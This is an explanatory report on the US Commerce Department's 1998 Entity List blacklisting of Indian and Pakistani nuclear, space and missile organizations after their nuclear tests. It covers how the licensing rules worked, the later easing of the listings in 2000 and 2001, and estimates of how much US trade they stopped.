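# US Blacklisting of Indian and Pakistani Nuclear, Space and Missile Organizations after the 1998 Nuclear Tests

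## What happened in 1998, and what is the Entity List?

In November 1998, six months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the US Commerce Department put the two countries' main nuclear, space, missile and military organizations on its Entity List. Exporting to the foreign organizations on this list requires a license that may not be needed for other buyers in the same country. Between 2000 and 2025, the department removed India's organizations in steps and added many more from Pakistan. The 1998 sanctions, often described as one measure, were several measures with different legal bases and durations, and the blacklisting of organizations came last.

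### The tests and the Glenn Amendment

India exploded three nuclear devices under the Rajasthan desert on May 11, 1998, and two more on May 13. It had tested only once before, in 1974. Prime Minister Atal Behari Vajpayee blamed a worsening security environment, alluding to China and Pakistan. Many analysts put more weight on the needs of his weak coalition, which had been in power only since March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. President Bill Clinton sent a team to Islamabad to persuade Pakistan not to test in response, but it failed. Pakistan announced five tests on May 28 and a sixth on May 30.

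The Glenn Amendment, named after Senator John Glenn of Ohio, is section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act. It obliges the president to impose sanctions on any "non-nuclear-weapon state" that explodes a nuclear device. The law uses the definition in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which counts only countries that exploded a device before January 1, 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India's first test, in 1974, came too late to qualify. The White House's *Sanctions Against India for Detonation of a Nuclear Explosive Device* (1998) records President Clinton's determination on May 13 that India was a non-nuclear-weapon state that had detonated a nuclear device. The White House's *Sanctions Against Pakistan for Detonation of a Nuclear Explosive Device* (1998) records the same determination about Pakistan on May 30.

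Seven sanctions then became compulsory. The US government had to:

1. end foreign aid, except humanitarian aid and food;
2. stop its own arms sales to the country and end licenses for private exports of military goods;
3. stop financing the country's arms purchases;
4. deny it credit, loan guarantees and other financial help from any US agency;
5. oppose loans and technical assistance to it from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF);
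6. forbid US banks to lend to its government, except for purchases of food and farm goods;
7. use export-control law to prohibit exports to it of "specific goods and technology".

No president had ever invoked the amendment, and no agency had written regulations for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. The administration took until June 18 to announce how it would apply the law. Clinton could not waive any of the seven sanctions on his own authority. He could have delayed them for up to 30 days of congressional session by certifying that immediate sanctions would harm national security, but he did not do this for either country. Certification would also have allowed expedited consideration of a waiver in Congress. The statute had no procedure for ending the sanctions, so relief required new legislation. The first relief act, which exempted government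 credit for food exports, became law on July 14, a day before bidding closed on a Pakistani tender for 365,000 tons of wheat that US farmers wanted to supply.

Only the seventh sanction applies to civilian technology, and its wording gives little detail. *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) paraphrases it as a ban on goods with nuclear applications, but the text has no such limit. Congress let the executive decide which goods to prohibit.

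### Money, sensitive goods, named buyers

The aid and finance sanctions applied to each country as a whole. The US Export-Import Bank, a government lender that supports American exports, stopped new business in India and estimated that this immediately affected about $500 million in exports. India lost $51.3 million in US aid in 1998, according to Morrow and Carriere. Pakistan had almost no US aid to lose, because Washington had cut it off in 1990 under an earlier nuclear law, the Pressler Amendment. More money was at stake in World Bank and IMF loans, which the G-8 governments agreed to postpone except for basic human needs.

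Most of these sanctions did not last long. In October Congress gave Clinton power to waive the financial sanctions for a year, and on November 7 the White House announced that he would restore the export-lending programs and lift the restrictions on US banks. The waiver law did not cover arms sales or export controls.

The Commerce Department, which handled export controls, took two separate steps. First, to carry out the seventh sanction, it began in June 1998 to refuse licenses for items it controlled for nuclear-nonproliferation or missile-technology reasons. This applied to every buyer in India and Pakistan, so a private Indian steelmaker faced the same refusal as a weapons laboratory. The department made narrow exceptions for civil aircraft safety and had separate rules for powerful computers.

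The blacklisting targeted particular customers but covered a much wider range of goods than the country-wide denial. In November, the Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998) named 40 Indian and 46 Pakistani bodies, along with a number of their subordinates. (The bureau, or BXA, ran the Entity List for the Commerce Department and became the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, in 2002.) BXA presented the country-wide denial as its execution of the Glenn Amendment and the listings as "discretionary measures" to supplement it. No statute required the blacklist. Commerce created it by regulation and could shorten it the same way, without an act of Congress.

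The order of events matters when measuring the blacklist's effect. Net capital inflows to India in April–June 1998 were about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, and Morrow and Carriere attribute part of the decline in capital flows after the tests to investors' expectations about sanctions. The November listings came too late to contribute to that quarter's fall, and by the time they took effect, Clinton had already announced the end of much of the financial pressure.

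### How a license decision works

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, only a relatively small percentage of these exports require a license application. An exporter, such as an American maker of office air conditioners with an order from India, can find out whether a sale requires one by working through the questions in the bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR*.

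The maker must first determine whether the product is "subject to the EAR", meaning covered by the rules. The rules cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts, and some foreign products made directly from US technology. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Items subject to the EAR* (2001) has the same four classes, so the rules covered much the same products in the years after the tests, though the details have changed since. A Japanese air conditioner with no US parts or technology is not covered. This is a standing weakness of any US listing, because the buyer may be able to get an equivalent elsewhere. Export-control officials call the extent to which buyers can do this "foreign availability".

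The next step is to classify the item. The Commerce Control List, part of the EAR, lists individual sensitive items and the reasons for controlling each, such as nuclear nonproliferation, missile technology or national security. A separate table, the Country Chart, shows which reasons require a license for which destinations, so the same instrument may need a license for one country but not another. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99. Our air conditioner is EAR99, and the Country Chart doesn't require a license for it.

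The exporter then has to check whether the buyer is on the Entity List. If it is, its entry states which items need a license. Some entries cover every item subject to the EAR, so the air conditioner would need a license. Others exclude EAR99 items, so the air conditioner can ship without one. In November 1998, Commerce used the broader kind for nuclear and missile organizations and the narrower kind for military ones.

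Even when a buyer is not listed, US exporters need a license for any item, including ordinary EAR99 goods, if they know or have reason to know that it is for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. This rule, called the catch-all control, dates from 1991. Cautious sellers ask the government when in doubt about a customer. Commerce received 1,008 license applications for India in the fiscal year that ended in September 1998, including 427 for EAR99 items that companies submitted because of proliferation concerns, according to the Commerce Department's *India and Pakistan*, part of a report to Congress. The catch-all was therefore already slowing sales of ordinary goods before the November list.

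An exporter who needs a license may still get one. Officials judge each application under a stated review policy. Under a policy of denial, they refuse it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a good reason not to, and under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they find a reason against it. Under case-by-case review, they start with no stated presumption either way. So the government can greatly ease or tighten the treatment of a listed organization while keeping it on the list. License exceptions, which allow many routine sales without a license application, are mostly unavailable for listed buyers.

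### The list before the tests

The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) had created the Entity List less than two years earlier, on February 3, 1997. *Entity List* (1997), the rule that established it, listed only Ben Gurion University in Israel, for exports of computers within a certain speed range.

The Entity List grew out of the catch-all control, which came from an initiative that President George H. W. Bush began in 1990 against the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The catch-all control required companies to work out for themselves which foreign customers were dangerous. The Entity List named some of them. The Bureau of Export Administration's *BXA Facts Entities* (1997) warned exporters that the list was not comprehensive and that they still had to check their customers.

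Indian and Pakistani organizations soon made up most of the Entity List. Bharat Electronics, a state-owned Indian maker of military electronics, was added in May 1997. On June 30, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) added two Indian nuclear laboratories, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research, and two Pakistani ones, Khan Research Laboratory and the Pakistan Institute for Nuclear Science and Technology. All four entries covered every item subject to the EAR. The bureau added Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories and Israel's nuclear center at Dimona the same day. By October 1, 1997, when the bureau reprinted the full list in *The Entity List* (1997), seven of its eleven entries were Indian or Pakistani.

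For these seven, the November 1998 rule tightened existing restrictions. The Bhabha centre had needed a license even for an American air conditioner since mid-1997. Under the 1998 rule, its applications faced a presumption of denial at best. If the centre had trouble buying American equipment in 1999, possible causes include the 1997 listing, the catch-all, and the nuclear export controls that suppliers had tightened after India's 1974 test.

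### The organizations

Eight bodies, four in each country, come up again and again in the history of the listings.

| Organization | What it does |
|---|---|
| Department of Atomic Energy (DAE), India | Runs India's nuclear program, for electricity and for weapons |
| Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), India | The DAE's main laboratory, near Mumbai; designs nuclear explosives and makes plutonium |
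| Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) | Builds satellites and the rockets that launch them; came under US missile sanctions in 1992 |
| Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), India | The defense ministry's research arm; develops ballistic missiles, among much else |
| Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) | Runs Pakistan's power reactors and nuclear fuel work, and does weapons work |
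| Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), Pakistan | Enriches uranium for weapons at Kahuta; also developed a liquid-fuel missile |
| National Development Complex (NDC), Pakistan | Develops solid-fuel ballistic missiles |
| Space and Upper Atmosphere Research Commission (SUPARCO), Pakistan | The national space agency; also worked on early missiles |

Several of these organizations include dozens of sites, some of which do harmless work. The DRDO helped to carry out the Indian tests, but it also has laboratories for army food and psychological research. In 1998 Commerce covered a subordinate entity, meaning a laboratory, plant or center that belongs to a listed parent, only if it named that entity. The entry for the DRDO's headquarters in New Delhi therefore did not cover its missile laboratory in Hyderabad, which needed its own entry. The catch-all still applied to any site that the department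 left out. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would extend many listings to a listed body's affiliates without naming them, but it later suspended the rule. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027.

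## Who was listed, and what could they no longer buy?

The rule of November 19, 1998 listed many more Indian organizations than Pakistani ones when subordinates are included. Commerce counted 40 Indian and 46 Pakistani bodies, but the table that the Bureau of Export Administration published gives each named subordinate its own row and runs to about 210 rows for India and about 90 for Pakistan. A few rows repeat a site under another name (Khan Research Laboratories appears three times). Without the repeats, the total is a little under 300, and Congress used the figure "nearly 300" when it objected to the list a year later.

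India's entries cover most of its atomic energy establishment, from uranium mines to power stations, as well as the space agency's rocket and satellite centers and 39 DRDO laboratories. More than 40 entries are for the ordnance factories, the state plants that make guns, ammunition and clothing for the armed forces, and the bodies that run and staff them. The Indian entries also include private engineering firms, such as Godrej & Boyce and Larsen & Toubro, and a handful of university departments. Pakistan's entries include Khan Research Laboratories, the atomic energy commission's reactors and mines, SUPARCO's rocket workshops, a naval dockyard, five fertilizer plants and 15 companies. Some of those companies have names that suggest a trading office rather than a factory, such as "ANZ Importers and Exporters".

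For the six months before the list came out, American exporters had to guess at some of the companies covered by the restrictions. On May 29, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Interim Guidance on Indian And Pakistan Export Control Licensing Policy* (1998) put every pending license application for either country on hold. It also suspended existing licenses for nuclear- and missile-controlled goods to the two governments and to state-affiliated companies "involved in proliferation activities", without naming the companies. When the list appeared, Roger Majak, the assistant secretary in charge, presented it in the Commerce Department announcement as a help to exporters because it clarified their responsibilities. It did clarify them, but it also placed new restrictions on a great many ordinary goods.

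### Three classes of buyer

Commerce sorted the names into three classes with different rules, so a seller had to know which class a customer was in. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Dual-use Export Control Sanctions* (1998), the bureau first posted the names on its website in two files, then split them into three because the two files caused confusion.

The government class covered state nuclear and missile organizations, such as BARC, ISRO, the DRDO's laboratories and Pakistan's atomic energy commission. Sellers needed a license to send them anything subject to the EAR. Officials denied licenses for items controlled for nuclear or missile reasons on the Commerce Control List, and applied a presumption of denial to everything else, including EAR99 goods.

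The company class consisted of private firms and parastatals, which are companies that the state owns or controls. It included Bharat Electronics, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, and Godrej & Boyce. Sellers needed the same licenses as for the government class and generally faced the same presumptions. But if an American seller already did business with the company, and neither that arrangement nor the proposed sale involved nuclear or missile work, officials considered the application case by case with a presumption of approval.

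The bureau defined an existing arrangement broadly. It could be a contract, a standing agreement to fill purchase orders, or just a long record of supplying the same item with no agreement in force. The seller had to attach proof to the application, and the bureau decided with other agencies whether it was sufficient. The exception never applied to nuclear- or missile-controlled items. In practice, it protected existing suppliers. An American firm that had sold valves to Larsen & Toubro's works at Hazira for years could expect to keep selling them, while a new American supplier with an identical valve could expect a refusal.

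The military category included India's ordnance factories and Pakistani sites such as ammunition plants and the naval dockyard. Sellers needed a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, so they could ship EAR99 goods without one. Officials denied license applications for items controlled for nuclear or missile reasons and reviewed all others with a presumption of denial.

The military class was therefore the mildest of the three, with some odd results. It included an establishment listed as the "Karachi CW & BW Warfare R&D Laboratory" (the initials stand for chemical and biological weapons), so the listing itself did not stop anyone from selling the laboratory ordinary supplies. Pakistan's Gadwal Uranium Enrichment Plant was also in the military class for 16 months before the bureau corrected what it described as an inadvertent error. A similar slip with Pakistan's Wah Munitions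 Plant lasted only eight days, until a correction in the Federal Register (1998), the US government's official gazette, extended the plant's license requirement to EAR99 goods. The catch-all control still applied to all three sites, and a seller would almost certainly have seen a reason to ask questions about a buyer named "Uranium Enrichment Plant".

Some exceptions applied to every class. Exporters could still ship certain items under license exceptions if they were needed to keep passenger aircraft safe, and officials judged other applications on aircraft safety case by case. Computers faced only a presumption of denial, even where the general rule for nuclear- and missile-controlled goods was outright refusal. The restrictions were never meant to cover food and farm goods, including fertilizer, but the November rule did not make this clear, and two weeks later the bureau announced that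 it would amend the text.

### What a listed buyer lost

Most of what a listed laboratory lost was services and information rather than shipped equipment. The Bureau of Export Administration's *India/Pakistan Inquiries* (1998), a sheet of questions and answers dated December 4, deals largely with these restrictions. An American company needed a license to send an engineer to install or repair a machine it had sold years earlier if the visit involved any parts, software or technical know-how subject to the EAR. The same rule applied to warranty work and to sending drawings to a listed company so that it could make a component for the American company to buy. This affected laboratories that already owned American instruments, which would eventually become unusable without spare parts or advice.

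Using an intermediary did little to help listed organizations avoid the license requirement. If a listed organization ordered goods for delivery to an unlisted one, the seller still needed a license whenever the listed organization took possession of the goods or was their final user.

According to the answers, Americans could still discuss future deals with a listed company, provided they transferred no controlled technology in the conversation. They could also invest in listed companies, unless they knew that their activities would directly assist weapons work. Listed organizations could buy anything made in India or Pakistan, although the American parts and manufacturing know-how used in those goods might need a separate license. For example, a BARC laboratory that couldn't get an American pump could buy a suitable Indian one.

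A shipment could still proceed under the old rules if it had left the exporter's premises by November 19 and the country by December 17.

### Named subordinates and everyone else

The rule applied only to the subordinates it named, so it had to specify exactly which parts of an organization it covered. For Larsen & Toubro, it named only the Hazira works; for Godrej & Boyce, two divisions; and for Bharat Heavy Electricals, plants or offices in five cities. It named the physics and aerospace engineering departments and the Space Technology Cell at the Indian Institute of Technology in Mumbai. An American supplier could need a license to sell a pump to the institute's physics department but not to its chemistry department.

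The catch-all control also applied to unlisted organizations, so a pump for the chemists still needed a license if it was for nuclear or missile work and the seller had reason to know. The government had already made that judgment for listed sites, but exporters had to make their own inquiries about unlisted ones and broke the law if they got the answer wrong. Commerce also said that an interagency task force would keep reviewing other organizations and might add them, so an organization's absence from the list did not mean it had been cleared.

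In 1998 the Commerce Department listed sites by name. Naming each site is clear for sellers, but the government has to know every site and keep the list current. Covering whole families of affiliates without naming them closes gaps, but sellers then have to work out who belongs to whom. Commerce did not keep to the 1998 approach in its later rules.

### One pump, one gauge, three buyers

Suppose an American company makes a plain water pump, which is EAR99, and a pressure gauge that Commerce controls for nuclear reasons because enrichment plants can use it. The company has three possible Indian customers: BARC, in the government class; the Ambajhari Ordnance Factory, in the military class; and a university chemistry laboratory that is not on the list. The table gives the outcome at three dates, assuming the seller has no reason to think the goods are for weapons. Otherwise, the catch-all would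 require a license in every case.

| Sale | December 1998 | After March 17, 2000 | After October 1, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump to BARC | License needed; presumption of denial | License needed; presumption of approval | License needed; presumption of approval |
| Pump to Ambajhari | No license needed | No license needed | No license needed (factory off the list) |
| Pump to the university | No license needed | No license needed | No license needed |
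| Gauge to BARC | Denied | Denied | License needed; case by case |
| Gauge to Ambajhari | Denied | Denied | License needed; case by case |
| Gauge to the university | Denied | Denied | License needed; case by case |

The three rows for the gauge are identical because the country-wide denial of nuclear-controlled goods already applied to everyone in India and Pakistan, so the Entity List made almost no difference for those goods. The effect of the blacklist itself, as opposed to the rest of the 1998 package, shows up in sales like that of the pump.

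The table leaves out a middle group of goods, those on the Commerce Control List for reasons other than nuclear or missile ones, such as some electronic test equipment. Until October 2001, officials reviewed license applications for these goods from BARC or Ambajhari with a presumption of denial. The university bought them under the ordinary rules, sometimes without a license. These were the only goods that listing took away from an ordnance factory.

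### How wide the net was

The government class included the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, a center for basic physics and mathematics, and the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai. Both came under the Department of Atomic Energy, as did several other academic institutes. For 16 months, American companies needed a license to sell the Chennai institute even an ordinary item such as a desk lamp, and US policy was to refuse the license by default.

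The DRDO entries were no more selective. Besides the missile laboratories in Hyderabad, they included the Defence Food Research Laboratory in Mysore and institutes for fire research, physiology, psychological research and "workstudy". The listed ordnance factories included two that made clothing and two that made parachutes.

Commerce said in the rule that it had determined that the bodies in the government and company classes were involved in nuclear or missile activities, and Majak said that the list followed "a thorough assessment of the best available information". It is hard to see what information would put a food laboratory in that group. A broad list could be defended on other grounds, because a nuclear laboratory that cannot buy an instrument might ask a sister institute to order it, and listing all the related institutes makes that harder. But Commerce did not make this argument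 in the rule, and the catch-all and the rule on drop shipments already covered sellers who knew that goods would be passed on.

The United States denied 995 applications for exports to India in the fiscal year that ended in September 1999, and 79% of these were for EAR99 products, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). The vast majority of the denials involved listed organizations. The report adds that most of the denied items were lower technology and widely available, and that American firms had likely lost the orders to other countries.

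### March 2000: fewer names, easier goods

In October 1999, Congress said in the defense spending law for the following year that the "broad application" of export controls to nearly 300 Indian and Pakistani organizations was inconsistent with specific national security interests of the United States, and that the list needed refining. It said controls should apply only to organizations that made "direct and material contributions" to missiles or weapons of mass destruction, and only to goods that could help with that work. Both statements were a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, but the law also required the president to report on the list within 60 days. The administration began a review and announced in December that it would drop 51 Indian names.

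The change took effect on March 17, 2000, with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations Entity List* (2000), which adopted Congress's wording on direct and material contributions. This was a stricter standard than the 1998 phrase, "involved in nuclear or missile activities". Of the 51 names removed, 30 were ordnance factories or their training schools, 14 were DRDO laboratories and seven were research institutes under the Department of Atomic Energy. They included the Tata Institute, the mathematicians, the food laboratory and the clothing and parachute factories. Bharat Heavy Electricals stayed on, but two of its five listed sites were removed.

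The removals helped some organizations much more than others. The 30 ordnance establishments had been in the military class and had never needed a license for EAR99 goods, so they regained access only to the middle group of controlled items. The Tata Institute could again buy ordinary American goods freely. None of the 51 regained access to nuclear- or missile-controlled goods, because the country-wide denial remained in force.

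The second part of the rule probably mattered more, and it applied to Pakistan as well. For the government and company classes, officials now started from a presumption of approval for EAR99 items. This addressed Congress's point about items as well as its point about organizations, but only partly, because sellers still needed a license for each sale. BARC still had to wait for US approval to buy a pump. The bureau expected the change to bring in more applications, presumably from companies that had not applied before because they expected a refusal.

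The presumption of denial remained for everything between EAR99 and the nuclear and missile categories. All the Pakistani names and about three quarters of the Indian ones stayed on the list. The Indian names that stayed included the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, India's nuclear safety regulator, and five ammonia plants that fertilizer companies ran next to plants making heavy water, a form of water that many of India's reactors need. The ammonia plants show how broadly "direct and material" could be interpreted, because they supplied the process that made heavy water for reactors, some of which produced plutonium for weapons.

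The rule also moved subordinates into appendices under their parent bodies and gave them the parent's class. The chemical and biological weapons laboratory in Karachi, a subordinate of Pakistan's Defence Science and Technology Organization, therefore moved from the military class to the government class. Sellers now needed a license to supply it with ordinary goods, 16 months after the listing.

### October 2001: a license, not an embargo

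President George W. Bush waived the remaining test sanctions on September 22, 2001, eleven days after the September 11 attacks, and the Commerce Department rewrote the list on October 1. The department also ended the country-wide policy of denying licenses for nuclear- and missile-controlled items. These items still needed a license for any buyer in India or Pakistan, but officials would judge each application case by case. License exceptions for these items became available again to buyers not on the list.

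A single rule also replaced the three classes and the exception for existing business. Sales to a listed body needed a license for every item subject to the EAR. Officials would consider items on the Commerce Control List case by case and presume approval for EAR99 goods. This was stricter than before in one small respect. Pakistan's Wah Chemical Product Plant and a research institute at the University of Karachi had been in the military class. Their suppliers had been free to ship EAR99 goods without a license but now needed one.

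What remained on the list was four Indian entries and 20 Pakistani ones, but these numbers understate how much was still covered, particularly for India:

- **Bharat Dynamics**, the state-owned missile maker.
- **Four DRDO laboratories**, three of them working on armaments and missiles and one on solid-state physics. The DRDO's headquarters was no longer on the list.
- **Department of Atomic Energy bodies**: BARC, the Indira Gandhi Centre, Indian Rare Earths, and all nuclear reactors, reprocessing and enrichment plants, heavy-water plants and the ammonia plants beside them.
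- **ISRO's headquarters and seven of its centers**. One of these, its tracking and command network, had not been on the earlier lists.

The atomic energy entry listed reactors as a category, whereas the 1998 list had named each site. That one entry covered dozens of places that had once been listed separately, as well as any reactor built later. Exporters had to work out for themselves whether a plant fell into the category, but Commerce no longer had to keep track of every new building at Trombay.

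Pakistan's 20 entries included Khan Research Laboratories, the atomic energy commission and SUPARCO, but most were companies. Twelve of the 15 Pakistani companies listed in 1998 were still there. All of India's private companies had come off, from Godrej & Boyce to small engineering works in Chennai, as had every Indian ordnance factory, while Pakistan's Wah Munitions Plant stayed. In the rule, Commerce did not explain the difference. It may have thought that large institutions built India's program, while Pakistan's relied on small firms to buy what it needed.

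In February 2002 the Congressional Research Service described these 24 entries as the "sole vestige" of the nuclear sanctions. This is slightly inaccurate, because BARC, the Indira Gandhi Centre and Khan Research Laboratories had all been on the list before the tests. An American company that wanted to sell BARC a pump in 2002 had to apply for a license, as it had in 1997. The bureau estimated that the application took 40 minutes to prepare, and the company could expect approval. To sell BARC the pressure gauge, the company had to argue for approval, which had not been possible for more than three years.

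## How much trade did the listings stop?

In July 1999 Roger Majak, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, estimated that the new controls had cost American companies a little over $150 million in sales to India in a year, about 4% of what the United States sold to India in 1998. For Pakistan, he reported refused licenses worth $1.3 million. These figures appear in the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999). They cover the country-wide denial of nuclear- and missile-controlled goods as well as the blacklist, and the year they describe began in May 1998, six months before Commerce published the names. The blacklist alone probably stopped less trade, and license records give a rough idea of how much.

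### Estimates for the whole sanctions package

Some much larger figures from 1998 and 1999 measure the effects of the sanctions package or of the tests in general, not of the listings. They include figures from the trade agency, the Indian government and the Institute for International Economics, a research institute in Washington.

| Figure for India | Whose estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
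| $4.2 billion | Morrow and Carriere | Fall in net capital inflows in April–June 1998, from all causes |
| $1.5 billion | Indian government | Cost of the sanctions to the economy over a year |
| $554 million | Institute for International Economics | US aid, credit and similar support lost in 1998 |
| $320 million | U.S. International Trade Commission | Cost of a ban on about 850 kinds of US goods |
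| Over $150 million | Commerce Department | US sales lost to export controls, May 1998 to April 1999 |

The Indian government's figure comes from an *Indian Express* report of June 1, 1998. The US government had not yet published a blacklist or announced how it would apply the sanctions, so the figure must have been a forecast.

The U.S. International Trade Commission made its estimate with a computer model of world trade. Its staff reviewed about 3,000 kinds of goods and identified about 850 that could conceivably help a nuclear or missile program. They assumed that the United States stopped selling any of these to India or Pakistan and ended government credit for grain sales. The estimated cost was $320 million for India, $57 million for Pakistan and $161 million for the United States. The Indian and Pakistani losses each equal about 0.1% of national output.

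The staff described their export cuts as an upper bound, and they look like a very high one. The 850 kinds of goods made up roughly $1.4 billion of American exports to India in 1995, including nearly all the iron and steel. That is about nine times Majak's estimate of the sales that companies actually lost. Unlike the blacklist, the model banned sales of these goods to every Indian buyer but let BARC buy anything else as freely as any other buyer could. The model also left out the sanctions on lending, so $320 million is not a full total for the sanctions package either.

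Morrow and Carriere studied capital flows rather than trade in goods, using daily Indian share prices to estimate how much of the fall in those flows the sanctions caused. Prices fell almost 10% relative to other Asian markets just after the United States announced the details of the sanctions on June 18, and rose about 12% after the Senate voted in July to exempt farm credit. Morrow and Carriere concluded that the sanctions significantly influenced investors, but that India's own budget and tariff plans mattered more. The $4.2 billion fall in capital flows equaled about 1% of India's annual output. India made up for it by selling over $4 billion of bonds to Indians living abroad, and by October its reserves were above their April level.

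Pakistan suffered a much heavier blow through the IMF. In April 1998 it had yet to receive $1.2 billion of a $1.56 billion IMF loan. After the tests, the United States and other member governments blocked the payments, and private lenders almost stopped lending. Pakistan's reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November. The government had also frozen foreign-currency accounts on the day of its first tests, which cut off money that Pakistanis abroad had been sending home.

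The two studies disagree about how much this hurt Pakistan. The U.S. International Trade Commission judged that the US sanctions had a small effect, noting that Pakistan's economy grew by 5.4% in 1998. But Morrow and Carriere put growth at 5.3% in the fiscal year that ended in June 1998, which was almost over when Pakistan tested, and at 3.1% in the following year. Their account of a serious setback is more convincing, but it describes the effects of withheld loans and frightened investors, not of the blacklist.

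### Why export totals are no help

The Commerce Department cited falling exports in its first assessment of the controls, in its 1999 foreign policy report. From January to August 1998, American companies sold India $529 million of industrial machinery, 25% less than in the same months of 1997. Total American exports to India fell by about 11%. These figures cannot show any effect of the listings, because the period ended more than two months before Commerce published the listings. More than four of the eight months also came before India's tests.

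Later totals reveal little about the effect of the listings either, because the listed bodies bought only a small part of what India imported, and a few aircraft could hide any change in their orders. Over all of 1998, exports to India fell by only 2.6%, so sales must have picked up after August. In the first quarter of 1999, the first full quarter with the blacklist in force, exports were 22% higher than a year earlier.

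In the same quarter, exports to Pakistan fell by 54%. More than half of the fall was in wheat, which the blacklist did not cover, and Pakistan was already cutting its imports from all countries under its IMF program.

Figures for single products can mislead too. The trade agency's staff looked for goods whose exports to India had fallen by $5 million or more in 1998 and asked the industry why. Ferronickel sales had fallen because a major American producer went out of business. Indian buyers of shredded steel scrap had found cheaper supplies in Russia, China and Europe. Makers of diesel and turbine engines blamed the sanctions for their losses, and exports of these engines and parts fell from $193 million in 1997 to $65 million in 1998. But 1997 had been an exceptional year, and exports in 1995 were only $69 million.

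### Licenses before and after

License records give a closer answer. In fiscal 1998, which ended that September, the Commerce Department received 1,008 applications for India, worth $566 million. By its own count, it approved 461 licenses worth $138 million, denied 211 applications worth $9 million and returned 677 without action. Many of the returned applications were for ordinary goods that raised no proliferation concern. The three outcomes total 1,349, about a third more than the number of applications received, probably because some decisions concerned applications from the previous year.

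One Indian buyer accounted for at least 230 license applications. About 100 more were for Indian nationals working at American technology companies, because giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology counts as an export. Most of the rest involved organizations that Commerce had since listed, so the department expected a considerable effect on US exports. It did not estimate the size of that effect because the new rules also covered goods that had never needed a license and had left no record.

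In the year before the sanctions, the Commerce Department licensed less than $10 million of the goods that it later refused to everyone in India, so the country-wide denial had little trade to stop. Yet Majak reported that refusals for India rose from $5.7 million in the year to April 1998 to $50.5 million in the next. Most of the rise must have come from unusual orders, stricter application of the catch-all controls, or refusals aimed at particular buyers.

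One American maker of aircraft gas turbines was refused licenses for an unusually large order, or set of orders, worth more than $22 million. If Commerce controlled the engines for missile reasons, as it does some gas turbines, the country-wide denial would have stopped them without any blacklist. Subtracting these engines and another $10 million for other sensitive goods leaves roughly $20 million of refusals to attribute to the listings. Some of these refusals may date from before November, because the administration had already said in June that it would presume denial for other controlled goods going to organizations involved in nuclear or missile work, though it had not yet named them.

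The remaining $100 million or so of Majak's estimate is sales that companies never tried to make because they expected a refusal. Majak's example was Bharat Electronics, which had been on the list since May 1997. In the year to April 1998, American suppliers filed 1,368 license applications for Bharat, worth $146.9 million. The next year they filed 218, worth $34.7 million. This $112 million drop is about as large as the whole estimate of untried sales, which suggests the estimate depends heavily on this one customer.

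The Bharat comparison is hard to reconcile with Commerce's total for India, which was only 1,008 applications received in fiscal 1998, a year that overlaps with Majak's first year by seven months. Both counts can be right only if a large part of Bharat's applications came in the summer of 1997, just after its listing, when its suppliers began to need licenses for parts that they had been shipping freely. That rush would also help explain why Commerce decided more applications in fiscal 1998 than it received. If the buyer with at least 230 applications that year was Bharat, and the true number was not much higher, then most of the fall to 218 happened before the tests. Some of the fall may also have come from suppliers who did not need to apply again, because US licenses were normally valid for two years.

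Majak's $150 million is therefore probably too high an estimate of the trade the listings stopped. The $20 million figure is probably too low, because it leaves out all the sales of ordinary goods that had needed no license and ended when Commerce listed the buyer in November 1998. A reasonable guess is that the listings cost American companies tens of millions of dollars a year in India, at least until Commerce eased the rules in March 2000.

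The number of refusals is easier to attribute to the listings than their value is. Commerce issued 995 refusals for India in fiscal 1999, nearly five times as many as the year before. Most were for EAR99 goods, which the country-wide denial did not cover, and most involved listed organizations. Commerce could have refused some of these sales under the catch-all, but the catch-all was also in force throughout the previous year, when Commerce refused far fewer. The listings, with their presumption of denial, are the obvious explanation for most of the increase.

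The listings had little licensed trade to stop in Pakistan. In fiscal 1997 and 1998 combined, the Commerce Department approved only four applications, worth $407,303, for sales to organizations it later listed. The department expected the country-wide denial of nuclear- and missile-controlled goods to cost about $1.3 million a year. In the year to April 1999, it denied 17 of 54 applications for Pakistan, and their total value was also $1.3 million. The blacklist could therefore have stopped very little licensed trade beyond what the country-wide denial stopped, but licensing records don't show what the listed buyers had previously bought without a license or through others.

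### Buying elsewhere

When an American company lost a sale, the Indian buyer could sometimes buy elsewhere. The Commerce Department acknowledged in its 1999 report that other countries had expressed some support for the US sanctions, but none had imposed new export controls on civilian goods with military uses. It also acknowledged that a considerable number of the items that Commerce controlled, but that the international control agreements did not cover, were available from many foreign suppliers.

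The blacklist mainly affected goods that Commerce classed as EAR99, such as resistors, pumps and desk lamps. Other supplier countries already controlled many nuclear- and missile-related items, so if the United States refused to sell one, Germany or Japan might refuse too. But hardly any other country restricted EAR99 goods. India also had other large suppliers. In 1996 it imported $3.2 billion of goods from the United States, $3.1 billion from Germany, $2.7 billion from the United Kingdom and $2.4 billion from Japan.

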